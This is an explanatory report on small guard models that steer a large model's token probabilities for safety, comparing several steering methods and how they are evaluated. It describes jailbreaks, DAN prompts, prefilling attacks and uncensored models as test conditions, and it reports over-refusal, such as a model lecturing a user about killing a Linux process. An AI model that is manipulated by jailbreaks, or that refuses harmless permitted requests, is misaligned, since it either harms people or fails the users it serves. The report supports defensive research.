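# Small guard models that steer a large model's token choices

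## How a language model picks tokens, and three ways to keep it safe

A large language model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time, choosing each from many possible continuations. Developers who want safe answers usually train the model beforehand to decline harmful requests, or check the finished answer and block it if it is unsafe. Another family of methods uses a small second model to change the large model's next-token probabilities as it writes. This is called *steering*; the small model is the *guard model* and the large one is the *target model*.

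Steering grew out of research on controlled text generation, which aimed to make a model write in a given tone or avoid insults. Researchers have tested it for safety mostly on open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network learns in training). These models are at the small end of the range, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives as under a billion to many trillions of parameters.

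### From logits to words

Language models work in tokens. A token is a word or a part of a word; in English most tokens are roughly whole words, often with a space attached. At each step the model takes in the *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That score is the *logit*. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

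probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "Sure" with a logit of 2 and "Sorry" with a logit of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, "Sure" gets a probability of 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88 and "Sorry" gets 1 / 8.39 = 0.12. The arithmetic is the same for real vocabularies, which are much larger.

The program still has to pick one token. Always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) produces generic and repetitive text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, so most systems *sample* instead, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the example, about one answer in eight would open with "Sorry". A setting called temperature divides all the logits by a fixed number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.88 to 0.98, and at 2 it falls to 0.73. The program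 adds the chosen token to the prefix, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds, and every choice affects the later ones. For example, a refusal is unlikely after "Sure, here is how".

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 12 and 10 would give the same two probabilities as 2 and 0. The simplest way to steer is therefore to add a positive or negative number to a token's logit. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "Sure" changes the pair to −1 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.27 and 0.73. Researchers often express the size of such a shift as a *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each token's new probability divided by its old one. The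 KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and about 1.0 for the shift in the example.

"Sure" still comes up 27% of the time, so someone who sends the same prompt ten times has about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Some steering methods try only to lower a token's probability, while others try to forbid the token altogether.

### Three places where safety can act

Two example requests from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presents a draft of its rules for how its models should behave, make the alternatives easier to compare. In one, a user asks for tips for getting away with shoplifting. In the other, the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI wants the model to refuse the would-be thief and answer the owner, but a good answer to the owner contains much of what the thief wanted to know. OpenAI accepts this and treats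 a thief's use of deterrence tips as misuse by a person rather than a fault of the model.

**In the weights.** Refusal training changes the target model itself. After the model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on pairs of replies, one labelled acceptable by people and the other unacceptable. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a user who wants to embezzle money. The acceptable reply declines because embezzling is a felony, and the unacceptable one starts with fake expense reports. Training on many such pairs changes the weights (the numbers inside the network) until the softmax gives "Sorry" a much higher probability than "Sure" for the thief's request. Nothing extra has to run when the model answers. Whether the shop owner gets help depends on how well the training has generalised. If the word "shoplifting" is now enough to trigger a refusal, the model refuses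 the owner too, and the developer's main remedy is more training.

An output classifier is a guard model that judges the text the target model has written and leaves the model's probabilities alone. If a thief asks for shoplifting tips and the target model writes them, the classifier takes in the request and the answer and returns a risk score. If the score is above a set threshold, the user sees a stock refusal instead. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example, can also screen the request before the target model answers. The classifier can only pass or block an answer. If a shop owner asks how to prevent theft and gets a page of useful warnings with one sentence too many about defeating security tags, the classifier can't remove just that sentence. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety gates in general stop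 a risky answer without determining what the target model should write in its place.

**On the next-token distribution.** Steering changes the token probabilities while the target model generates its answer. For the thief's request, the guard model lowers the logit of "Sure" at the first position, which makes "Sorry" the likely opening, and the target model writes the rest of the refusal. If the target model picks "Sure" anyway, the guard model can act again at later tokens. For the shop owner's request, the guard model would ideally do nothing for most of the answer. It would act only if the text drifted from what staff should watch for towards how to beat a particular tag, by lowering the logits of the tokens that lead there.

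This approach can still fail. A guard model that reacts to the word "shoplifting" alone will steer the answer to the owner's question into a refusal, just as clumsy training would. If the guard model steers too briefly, the answer may start with an apology but still include the tips.

*CARE* (2025), which describes one of the steering systems, divides the field similarly, into training, filters on inputs and outputs, and intervention during decoding, the step at which the program selects a token. A developer can combine all three by steering a model that has had refusal training and checking its output with a classifier.

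### What steering needs and what it offers

Refusal training requires access to the model's weights, but only during training. An output classifier needs only text, so anyone can put one around any model, including a model they reach only over the internet. Steering requires access at every step to either the target model's logits or its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network computes on its way to the logits. The guard model of Einbinder and colleagues, for instance, is a small classifier that takes the target model's hidden states as input. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that requiring this kind of access often rules out closed systems.

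In practice, an outside developer can steer a model with public weights on their own machines, but for most closed models only the company that runs the model can do it properly. OpenAI offers a setting on some of its models, `logit_bias`, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the customer names. The customer sets it once per request, so the same bias applies at every position, while steering needs a new correction for each prefix. The interface can also report probabilities, but OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a maximum of five of the most likely tokens at each position. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, its page for customers who call Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists both the bias and probability settings as ignored, and adds that its newer models reject any temperature below 1.

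A guard model's logits can be combined directly with the target model's only if both models split text into the same tokens and number them the same way, which models from different families generally do not. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) work around this by translating the guard model's most likely tokens into the target model's vocabulary at each step.

Steering leaves the target model's weights unchanged and can change an answer, whereas a classifier can only withhold it. Einbinder and colleagues note that retraining the target model is expensive and can reduce its general ability, and that developers have to repeat it whenever the target model or the safety goal changes. With steering, they can instead replace the guard model or adjust its influence with a single number. Someone usually still has to train the guard model, though, and one that depends on a particular target model's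 hidden states will need retraining for a different target.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named a weakness of refusal training that matters for nearly every steering method. Alignment is *shallow* if training has changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, enough to produce a standard refusal, and has left the later ones close to those of the model before safety training. This happens partly because people write example refusals that refuse from the first word, and hardly anyone writes a reply that starts to comply and then stops. Once an answer has opened with "Sure, here is", little in the weights pulls it back, and attackers exploit this. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but training doesn't have to produce this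 result. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged schedule whose effect reaches well beyond the opening.

### How researchers measure the result

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is better. Qi and colleagues use the term only when an attacker has altered the prompt or retrained the model on harmful examples, and they call the same share without an attack the harmfulness rate. Since both are calculated the same way, this report calls both the attack success rate.

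A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of *over-refusal*, which is declining a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test set for over-refusal, counts any refusal where "a safe and plausible answer is possible", and includes the shop owner's question as a borderline case. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cruder case, in which a user asked how to kill a process on a Linux computer and an early model lectured them on the ethics of killing. The textbook adds that such refusals have become less prominent.

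*Task accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a test with a known key, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It shows whether steering has made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Chawla and colleagues, for example, extract the number from each answer and compare it with the key. This detects broken reasoning, but not whether correct answers have become stiffer, vaguer or full of warnings.

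*Similarity to the unsteered answer* measures how much steering changes an answer. Einbinder and colleagues generate one answer with steering and one without, use a separate model to convert each into a vector that represents its meaning, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. High similarity is desirable only where the unsteered answer was safe, since steering should turn a recipe for a bomb into something very different. Random sampling also makes the figure harder to interpret, because two unsteered answers to the same prompt already differ. A related measure is the rate of *needless intervention*, the share of answers that the guard model changed even though they would have been safe without it.

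Measurements of attack success and over-refusal depend on how answers are classified as refusals or as harmful. One common method, which takes little compute, is to match phrases. Chawla and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any of 22 phrases, including "sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and "harmful". The other common method is to ask a judge, usually another language model, whether the answer is harmful.

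Phrase matching and a judge can disagree in either direction. If the target model responds to the thief with garbled, repetitive text, phrase matching detects no refusal, while a judge correctly finds no harm. The same happens if the model refuses politely in unusual words, for example by offering to talk about budgeting instead. If an answer opens with "Sorry" and then explains how to remove a security tag, phrase matching counts it as a refusal, while a competent judge labels it harmful. Phrase matching also counts a good answer to the shop owner as an over-refusal if it mentions that shoplifting is illegal. Subtracting a refusal rate from 100% therefore doesn't give an attack success rate.

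*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the target model did what the user asked from whether the result could hurt anyone, two questions that judges tend to mix. In the paper's example, a request for fake news produces an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. The model has complied, in a way, and nobody will come to harm, so the verdict depends on which question the judge's instructions stress. If the judge scores answers from 1 to 5, the verdict also depends on the score at which the researchers start to count an answer as harmful.

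## Adding the preferences of a small safety-tuned pair: DExperts to SecDecoding

Steering for safety began with toxic text, such as the insults and slurs that a model trained on web pages can produce even after a harmless prompt. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reduced it with two small language models. The *expert* was trained on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the *anti-expert* on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. Both receive the same prefix as the target model and compute logits for the next token. DExperts adds the expert's logits to the target's and subtracts the anti-expert's, so a token loses probability if it is more typical of the toxic comments than of the clean ones. It samples only from tokens that the target model already rates as likely, which keeps the small models from introducing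 odd words.

The target was GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, which wrote 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Without steering, at least one of the 25 was toxic for 52% of the prompts, according to an automatic classifier. With steering, the figure was 12 to 13%, whether the pair was built on GPT-2 Small or GPT-2 Large. Human raters also found the steered text less toxic, though by a much smaller margin. Steering made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a larger language model to predict, rose from 25 to 32 with the large pair and 38 with the small one.

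Using the expert alone reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation only from 52% to 46%, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two small models. With only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor (GPU), the method roughly matched GeDi, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada through an interface that returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, reducing the share from 52% to 11%.

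*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a single small model, with 345 million parameters. It ran this model twice per token, once with a label for wanted text and once with a label for unwanted text, and used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each candidate token was to belong to the wanted kind. Human raters scored the toxicity of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 3 without GeDi and 1.17 with it. Generating each token took about 60% longer with GeDi.

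### The logit-difference rule

DExperts needs a collection of bad text to train the anti-expert on. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, dropped that requirement. Their method, proxy-tuning, takes a small model that a developer has already tuned to be a safe and helpful assistant, and pairs it with the same model from before the tuning. The arithmetic is that of DExperts:

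new logit = target logit + α × (tuned small logit − untuned small logit)

α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the target model has logits of 2 for "comply" and 0 for "refuse", as in the earlier example with "Sure" and "Sorry". Tuning has lowered the small model's logit for "comply" by 2 and raised its logit for "refuse" by 1, so the differences are −2 and +1.

| α | New logit, "comply" | New logit, "refuse" | Probability of refusal |
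|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 0.98 |

In terms of probabilities, the same rule multiplies the target's probability for each token by (tuned probability / untuned probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, tuning moved the small model's logits 3 units towards refusal, so each unit of α multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(3), or about 20.

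The rule subtracts the untuned small model's logits from the safety-tuned one's to isolate the change that tuning made. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) calls this change a "behavior delta" and treats a tuned model's logits as the sum of its logits before tuning and its delta. The target model's own delta is unknown because nobody has tuned it, so the rule adds the small model's delta to the target's logits instead.

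Subtracting the untuned small model's logits from the tuned one's cancels whatever safety tuning left unchanged. Suppose both versions wrongly favor "Sydney" over "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, with logits of 4 and 3. The differences are zero, so the target model still correctly favors "Canberra". Adding the tuned model's logits without the subtraction would have pushed the target towards "Sydney".

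This works only to the extent that tuning would have changed the large model in the same way as the small one. Besides safety, the subtraction also keeps everything else that tuning changed, which usually includes tone, layout and how often the model hedges.

### What proxy-tuning transferred

The proxy-tuning experiments used Meta's Llama 2 family. The 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version steered untuned models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, at α = 1. In one test, the models had to continue a list of hateful statements. The untuned models wrote toxic text 70% and 67% of the time, respectively, and steering brought both figures to about zero. The small chat model also scored zero, so it could have handled this test by itself. Steering added the larger model's ability. On school mathematics problems, the steered 70-billion-parameter model got 32% right, compared with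 23% for the small chat model and 10% for the same large model without steering. Meta's chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model got 52%. Averaged over five tests, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and that chat version.

Steering changed the most likely token at 14% of positions in the mathematics answers and at 25% in the answers to hateful prompts, most often near the start. Steering only the first few tokens worked poorly, because the untuned target soon began to repeat itself. A target model already trained for conversation needs less steering after those first tokens.

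On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, answers became steadily more truthful as the steering strength α rose to 2, but they were most informative at α = 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

Proxy-tuning also has the usual limits on access and vocabulary. When the same researchers tried it on GPT-3.5, the interface could not continue a partly written answer, so they could steer only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) offers a possible solution to the vocabulary problem by applying the rule to bytes instead of tokens. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, which is from another family, to better results than either Llama or the small tuned model achieved alone.

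### SecDecoding: strength from disagreement

Proxy-tuning turns an untuned model into an assistant. For safety, the target model is usually already an assistant, and steering should leave most of its answers unchanged. A fixed α can't do this well, and applying the contrast throughout an answer can ruin the text, as the section on CARE shows. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore recomputes α at every token.

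Two preliminary experiments shaped the design. In the first, the researchers sent 100 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to several models and forced the first word of each answer. When Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model, had to begin with "I'm", the attack success rate fell from 85% to 19%. Because alignment is shallow in this way, a guard model only has to get the opening right. In the second experiment, they tuned models to refuse and found that tuning raised the probability of words such as "sorry" even when the tuned model still complied. The difference between a guard model's tuned and untuned versions can therefore be useful even for an attack that succeeds against the tuned version.

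The guard is a pair of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tuned one of them on just 54 examples. Thirty-six were harmful requests paired with refusals from a larger model. The other 18 were ordinary questions paired with the small model's own earlier answers, to change its behavior on harmless prompts as little as possible. This helps because the subtraction keeps every effect of tuning, and here tuning should have few effects besides refusal.

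At each token, the program looks at a fixed list of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "illegal", plus a few that signal consent, such as "Sure". It ignores those that both small models consider very unlikely. For the rest, it adds up how far the two models' probabilities lie apart. This sum, the disagreement, sets the strength:

α = 10 × (1 − exp(−10 × disagreement)) × exp(−0.05 × (position − 1))

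At the first token, a disagreement of 0.01 gives an α of about 1, a disagreement of 0.1 gives 6.3, and 0.5 gives 9.9. If the shop owner asks how to prevent theft, both small models should begin their answers similarly, so α should stay close to zero. If the would-be thief asks for tips, the tuned model shifts towards "Sorry", the untuned one doesn't, and α rises sharply. An α of 1 would imitate a tuned target, and an α near 10 goes far beyond that. In the two-token example, it would reduce the probability of "comply" to less than one in a trillion.

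The last factor halves the steering strength α about every 14 tokens. However much the small models disagree, α is below 1 from the 48th token on, and after about 320 tokens it falls below the cut-off and the program stops steering. SecDecoding therefore mainly guards the opening of an answer. If an answer starts harmlessly and turns dangerous in its third paragraph, little steering is left to stop it.

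### How SecDecoding performed

Wang and colleagues disguised 50 harmful requests with seven kinds of attack, including optimised strings of nonsense characters, nested stories, and translation into other languages. Three of the four target models were "uncensored" versions, from which other developers had removed the refusal training. The last column of the table gives results for a separate set of prompts called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tell the model to play a character without rules.

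| Target model | Seven attacks, average success | DAN prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% → 1% | 85% → 28% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% → 8% | 93% → 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% → 3% | 86% → 33% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% → 12% | 97% → 44% |

These reductions are large, and they extend to targets about 50 to 70 times the size of the guard models, which few experiments in this field attempt. But the steering is weaker on the two large targets, where more attacks succeed than on the small ones. The gain is also smaller when the target has kept its refusal training. On the standard version of Qwen2-72B, steering reduced the attack success rate from 9% to 2%.

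Wang and colleagues' way of counting successes probably overstates how well SecDecoding works. They generated only the first 32 tokens of each answer and counted the answer as a refusal if those tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". SecDecoding raises the probability of these same words at the start of an answer. The paper doesn't report having a judge check full-length answers, so the drop from 68% to 1% measures how often answers open with a refusal more than how often they are safe.

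The researchers also report near-perfect results for GPT-3.5. However, its attack success rates are identical to those of Qwen2-7B for all five attacks, both without steering and with SecDecoding. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same ten numbers, so these results are best set aside.

The loss of helpfulness depended on the model family. Qwen2-7B lost almost nothing. Its accuracy went from 64.0% to 64.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 57.5% to 56.8% on TruthfulQA. Llama 3 8B kept its MMLU score to within a point but fell from 51.9% to 43.2% on TruthfulQA, and Llama 3 70B fell from 66.2% to 54.4%. When another language model graded longer answers from 1 to 5, the helpfulness of Llama 3 70B dropped from 4.7 to 4.3 and its depth from 4.5 to 3.8. MMLU and TruthfulQA use only the first token of each answer, the letter of the chosen option, so they don't measure how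 steering affects an explanation of several paragraphs. None of these tests targets over-refusal, either. Because the method multiplies small differences by up to 10, it could well make the model refuse the shop owner, and the results don't rule that out.

SecDecoding runs three models instead of one, which cut the speed of Qwen2-72B from 3.7 to 2.5 tokens per second and that of Llama 3 70B from 7.2 to 2.3. Wang and colleagues recovered the lost speed with speculative decoding, in which the small tuned model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Qwen2-72B then reached 5.6 tokens per second, about 50% faster than without any defence, and Llama 3 70B returned to 7.2. But the undefended models ran without speculative decoding, which would have made them faster too. The figures therefore show that a developer can add both SecDecoding and speculative decoding to a plain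 system without slowing it down, but not that the defence itself makes a model faster.

In a further test, a small Llama pair steered the Qwen2 models, with a rough translation between the two vocabularies. Most attacks still failed, but Wang and colleagues noticed that the two families sometimes favour different refusals, which can cause a failure specific to adding logits. If the target favours "I cannot" and the guard model favours "Sorry", the correction can lower the score of the first without raising the second enough, and an unsafe token may then score highest.

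### Waiting for disagreement to build up

SecDecoding steers most strongly at the start of an answer because refusals usually happen there. Some interfaces let an attacker write the first words of the answer, which gets past that point before any steering starts. Wang and colleagues did not test this *prefilling attack*. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead steers wherever disagreement has built up, regardless of position.

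The "neuron" of the title is a running total that the program keeps outside both networks. At each token, the program measures how much the target model's probabilities differ from those of a small tuned model, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It shrinks the old total by a fixed fraction and adds the new difference. When the total reaches a threshold, the program steers that one token and resets the total. Otherwise the target model picks its token alone.

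Suppose the running total is halved at each token before the new disagreement is added, and steering starts when the total reaches 0.75. A disagreement of 0.8 triggers steering immediately. Two disagreements of 0.5 in a row trigger it at the second token, because 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A single disagreement of 0.3 doesn't trigger it, and its contribution to the total halves with each later token.

Steering here means mixing probabilities, as in SafeDecoding, an earlier method:

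new probability = target probability + α × (tuned small probability − target probability)

The predictions of a 1-billion-parameter model differ from those of an 8-billion-parameter model in many ways unrelated to safety. With no untuned small model to subtract, all these differences enter the total. At α = 0.9, the small model almost entirely determines the steered tokens, so its errors carry over into them.

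A second check is meant to keep this from harming ordinary answers. Before writing, the target model rates the prompt from 0 to 10 for severity, for how actionable the requested information is, for signs of evasion, and for whether it targets someone. The program combines the severity score with the two highest of the other three. If the result is above 5, it sets α to 0.9 for the whole answer; otherwise, it sets α to 0.1. If the thief's request scored 3 for severity, 8 for actionability, 8 for evasion and 2 for targeting, the result would be 3/2 + 8/2 = 5.5, so α would be 0.9 and the small model would take over whenever the total reached the threshold. The shop owner's question should score far lower, and at α = 0.1 the small model rarely changes the token chosen.

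Shen and colleagues tested targets of 7 and 8 billion parameters and used a separate language model to judge the answers. On Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, the gate cut the success rates of three kinds of jailbreak from 76–96% to 2–6%. When the attacker wrote the first 40 tokens of the answer, the rate fell from 67% to 8%, while SafeDecoding left it at 66%. On Llama 3.1 8B, that rate fell from 46% to 4%. Qwen3-8B already resisted most of these attacks, so the gate made little difference. Some of the improvement may come from training the small models on Qi and colleagues' examples of answers that turn from compliance to refusal partway through.

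The paper attributes much of this to the neuron-like design, based on a comparison with other gates at equal thresholds. With the threshold at 1.0, a gate based on a moving average let 72 to 96% of attacks through, against 2 to 8% for the neuron. But a moving average of numbers between 0 and 1 almost never reaches 1.0, while the neuron's running total easily does, so the moving-average gate probably never triggered. At a threshold of 0.5, the gap is much smaller, with 0 to 14% of attacks getting past the moving average and 0 to 2% getting past the neuron.

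Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for Vicuna and from 81.5% to 78.8% for Llama 3.1, and stayed the same for Qwen3. Over-refusal got worse for all three. On FalseReject, a test made up entirely of harmless requests that look harmful, the score for acceptable responses dropped from 79% to 65% for Vicuna, from 22% to 17% for Llama and from 60% to 45% for Qwen3. Shen and colleagues write that their method avoids more false refusals, which is inconsistent with their own results. The gate also saves little computing, because the small model has to run at every token so that the program can measure the disagreement.

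### When the guard model is itself unsure

Both methods so far treat the small model's advice as good once steering has started. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) question this in *To Intervene or Not*. They tested an existing method, Nudging, which replaces the target model's token with the small model's choice whenever the target's most likely token has a probability below 0.4. Across nine models from three families, the benefit depended heavily on the pairing. On school mathematics, an untuned Llama 8B gained 48 percentage points with a small Gemma model as its guide and only 16 with a small Qwen model.

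On three of six tests, pairs in which the small model intervened more often did worse, particularly when it supplied more than about 20% of the tokens. Gan and colleagues suggest that where the large model is uncertain, the small one often is too, so its bad suggestion leaves the text in a confusing state and makes the large model uncertain again. Mismatched vocabularies did not explain the pattern. The number of interventions did not explain it either, since capping them at 15% made all four tested pairs worse. A high intervention rate seems to be a symptom of a bad match, so a developer can measure it on a small sample as a warning sign before running a full evaluation.

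Their own method, BlendIn, keeps the 0.4 trigger but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of replacing one model's with the other's. The guard model's weight is its top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the target also assigns some probability to the guard's top token. Suppose the target gives "Sure" 0.30 and "Sorry" 0.20, while the guard gives them 0.05 and 0.60. The guard's weight is then 0.60/0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.69, and the mixture gives "Sorry" 0.47 and "Sure" 0.13. The guard's weight would be lower if it were less certain.

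The reported gain of "up to 50%" comes from a sample of 100 prompts from XSTest, a safety test set, on which one pair's score rose from 0.10 to 0.15, a difference of five prompts. On the full test sets, BlendIn improved on Nudging by 0 to 0.02, which is within the margin of error. The same pair scored 0.90 on the full XSTest with either method. Chance can't explain the gap between 0.10 and 0.90, so the sample's figures deserve little trust. The finding that frequent intervention is a sign of a bad pairing has better support than the proposed fix.

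For safety, BlendIn's trigger is a bigger problem than the weights. It fires only when the target model is uncertain, and a successful jailbreak may leave the target quite certain. In the two-token example, "Sure" has a probability of 0.88, more than twice the threshold, so BlendIn would not consult the guard model about the most dangerous token of the answer. SecDecoding's trigger does not depend on the target's confidence, so it would fire here if tuning had moved the small model towards refusal.

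## Scoring unfinished answers: Controlled Decoding

The methods in the previous section steer the target model towards the tokens that a small safety-tuned model would pick next. A guard model can instead estimate how the answer will end. Suppose the shop owner asks about shoplifting, and the target model could begin with either "Staff should watch for" or "The easiest items to take are". Neither opening is harmful yet, but the second is much more likely to lead to tips for a thief. A guard model that predicts this can steer the target model away from that opening before the answer becomes harmful.

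In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out how to use such predictions while changing the target model's probabilities as little as possible. They call the guard model a *prefix scorer* because it scores the prompt plus whatever the target model has written so far.

### Deriving the rule

The method starts from a *reward*, a number that rates a finished answer. For safety, the simplest choice is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The *value* of a prefix is the average reward the target model would get if it finished the answer from that point many times without steering. If nine out of ten continuations are safe, the value is 0.9.

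Suppose the target model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B a probability of 0.3. The value is 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B, so without steering the expected value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Choosing B every time would raise it to 0.9. But the target model's probabilities also contain what it has learned about grammar, facts and style, and overriding them completely could ruin the text. Mudgal and colleagues therefore look for the new probabilities that maximise

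λ × (gain in expected value) − (KL divergence from the target model's probabilities)

where λ sets how much safety counts against staying close to the target model. The solution takes three steps. Write p for the target model's probability of a token, q for the new probability and V for the value after that token. The value before the choice doesn't depend on q, so it can be dropped. What remains is the sum over all tokens of

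q × (λV − log(q / p)) = q × log(p × exp(λV) / q)

The products p × exp(λV) don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, turns them into proper probabilities, and the whole expression becomes log Z minus the KL divergence of q from those probabilities. Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is to make the divergence zero by setting q equal to them:

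new probability = target probability × exp(λ × value) / Z

With λ = 2, token B gets 0.3 × exp(1.8) = 1.81 and token A gets 0.7 × exp(0.4) = 1.04. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give probabilities of about 0.63 for B and 0.37 for A. The table compares B's 0.63 with other probabilities for B.

| Probability of B | Expected value | KL divergence | Objective at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no steering) | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
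| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 | −0.22 |

At λ = 2, always choosing B is worse than not steering. At λ = 5, safety counts for more, and the rule gives B a probability of about 0.93 and A about 0.07.

The rule adds λ × value to each token's logit. Proxy-tuning also adds a term to each logit, but its term is the difference between two small models rather than a prediction about the finished answer. Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the rule changes nothing where all tokens have the same value. During most of a good answer to the shop owner, nearly every plausible token leads to a safe ending, so the steering should be weak. It is just as weak where every token leads to an equally unsafe ending.

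When values lie between 0 and 1, the rule can also change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of exp(λ), or about 148 at λ = 5. If a jailbreak gives "Sure" a probability of 0.999 and "Sorry" 0.001, even a perfect scorer with λ = 5 raises "Sorry" only to 0.13. To allow larger changes, a developer can increase λ or use the logarithm of the probability of safety as the reward, since the logarithm has no lower limit.

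### FUDGE, and how to train the scorer

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) had already used predictions from unfinished text to give the finished text a chosen property, such as a topic or a formal tone. It multiplies each token's probability by the predicted probability that the finished text will have the property. In the example, out of 100 unsteered answers, 70 begin with A and 14 of those end safely, while 30 begin with B and 27 of those end safely. Of the 41 safe answers, 27 begin with B, so FUDGE gives B a probability of 27/41, or 0.66. This is Bayes' rule, and it makes the target model write as it already does when its answer happens to be safe. Controlled Decoding adds the adjustable strength λ and the link to KL divergence.

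Yang and Klein's poetry test shows why predicting the end helps. The target, GPT-2 Medium, had to complete a rhyming couplet after each of 154 first lines by Shakespeare. Each completion needed ten syllables in the right rhythm, a rhyme, and the end of a sentence. The model never succeeded without steering, but it succeeded 44% of the time with FUDGE, compared with 21% for a version fine-tuned for the task. In one example, the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" was a reasonable next word, but it would have come too early. FUDGE put "pretty" first so that "clear" landed on the tenth syllable, which a scorer that judged only the text so far would have had no reason to do.

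To create training data for a prefix scorer, researchers have the target model answer a large set of prompts and use a reward model or a rule to score each finished answer. Each answer is then split into all its prefixes, and every prefix is labelled with the score of the whole answer, so an answer of 300 tokens provides 300 training examples. The scorer learns to predict the label from the prefix by minimising the squared error.

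The labels are crude, because a harmless opening gets a 0 whenever the answer later turns harmful. The squared error corrects for this, since it is smallest when the prediction equals the average of the labels. If 41% of the continuations of a prefix are safe, the best prediction is 0.41, although every label is 0 or 1. Mudgal and colleagues, who call this version CD-FUDGE, proved that its training steps point, on average, in the same direction as steps based on the true values. Most long prefixes occur only once in the data, so the scorer has to generalise from similar ones.

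Controlled Decoding's own alternative, CD-Q, uses less noisy labels. The value of a prefix must equal the average of the values one token later, weighted by the target model's probabilities, just as 0.41 was the weighted average of 0.2 and 0.9. CD-Q therefore trains the scorer to match this average of its own predictions, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the answer. Over many rounds of training, the scores of early prefixes come to reflect that final reward. The training answers can come from any source, but each training step takes more computation because it needs the target model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. When both scorers were tested on predicting the length of finished answers, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier.

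Both versions depend on the target model because a value describes how one particular model would finish an answer. After "I can't recommend stealing, but", a model with refusal training will probably suggest talking to someone about money, while an uncensored model may well give the tips. A scorer trained on the first model's answers would rate this prefix as safe and fail to steer the uncensored model. The sampled answers for CD-FUDGE must therefore come from the target model itself. CD-Q can use answers from other sources because the average it trains on is weighted by the target model's probabilities.

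Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, object to this dependence. Suppose one opening leads half the time to the best possible answer, with a reward of 6, and half the time to a terrible one, with a reward of −6, so its value is 0. A second opening always leads to a decent answer with a reward of 4. Controlled Decoding scores the second opening higher, even though later steering could have led the target model from the first opening to the best answer. Their own scorer predicts the best reward that a prefix can still reach, so it scores the first opening higher.

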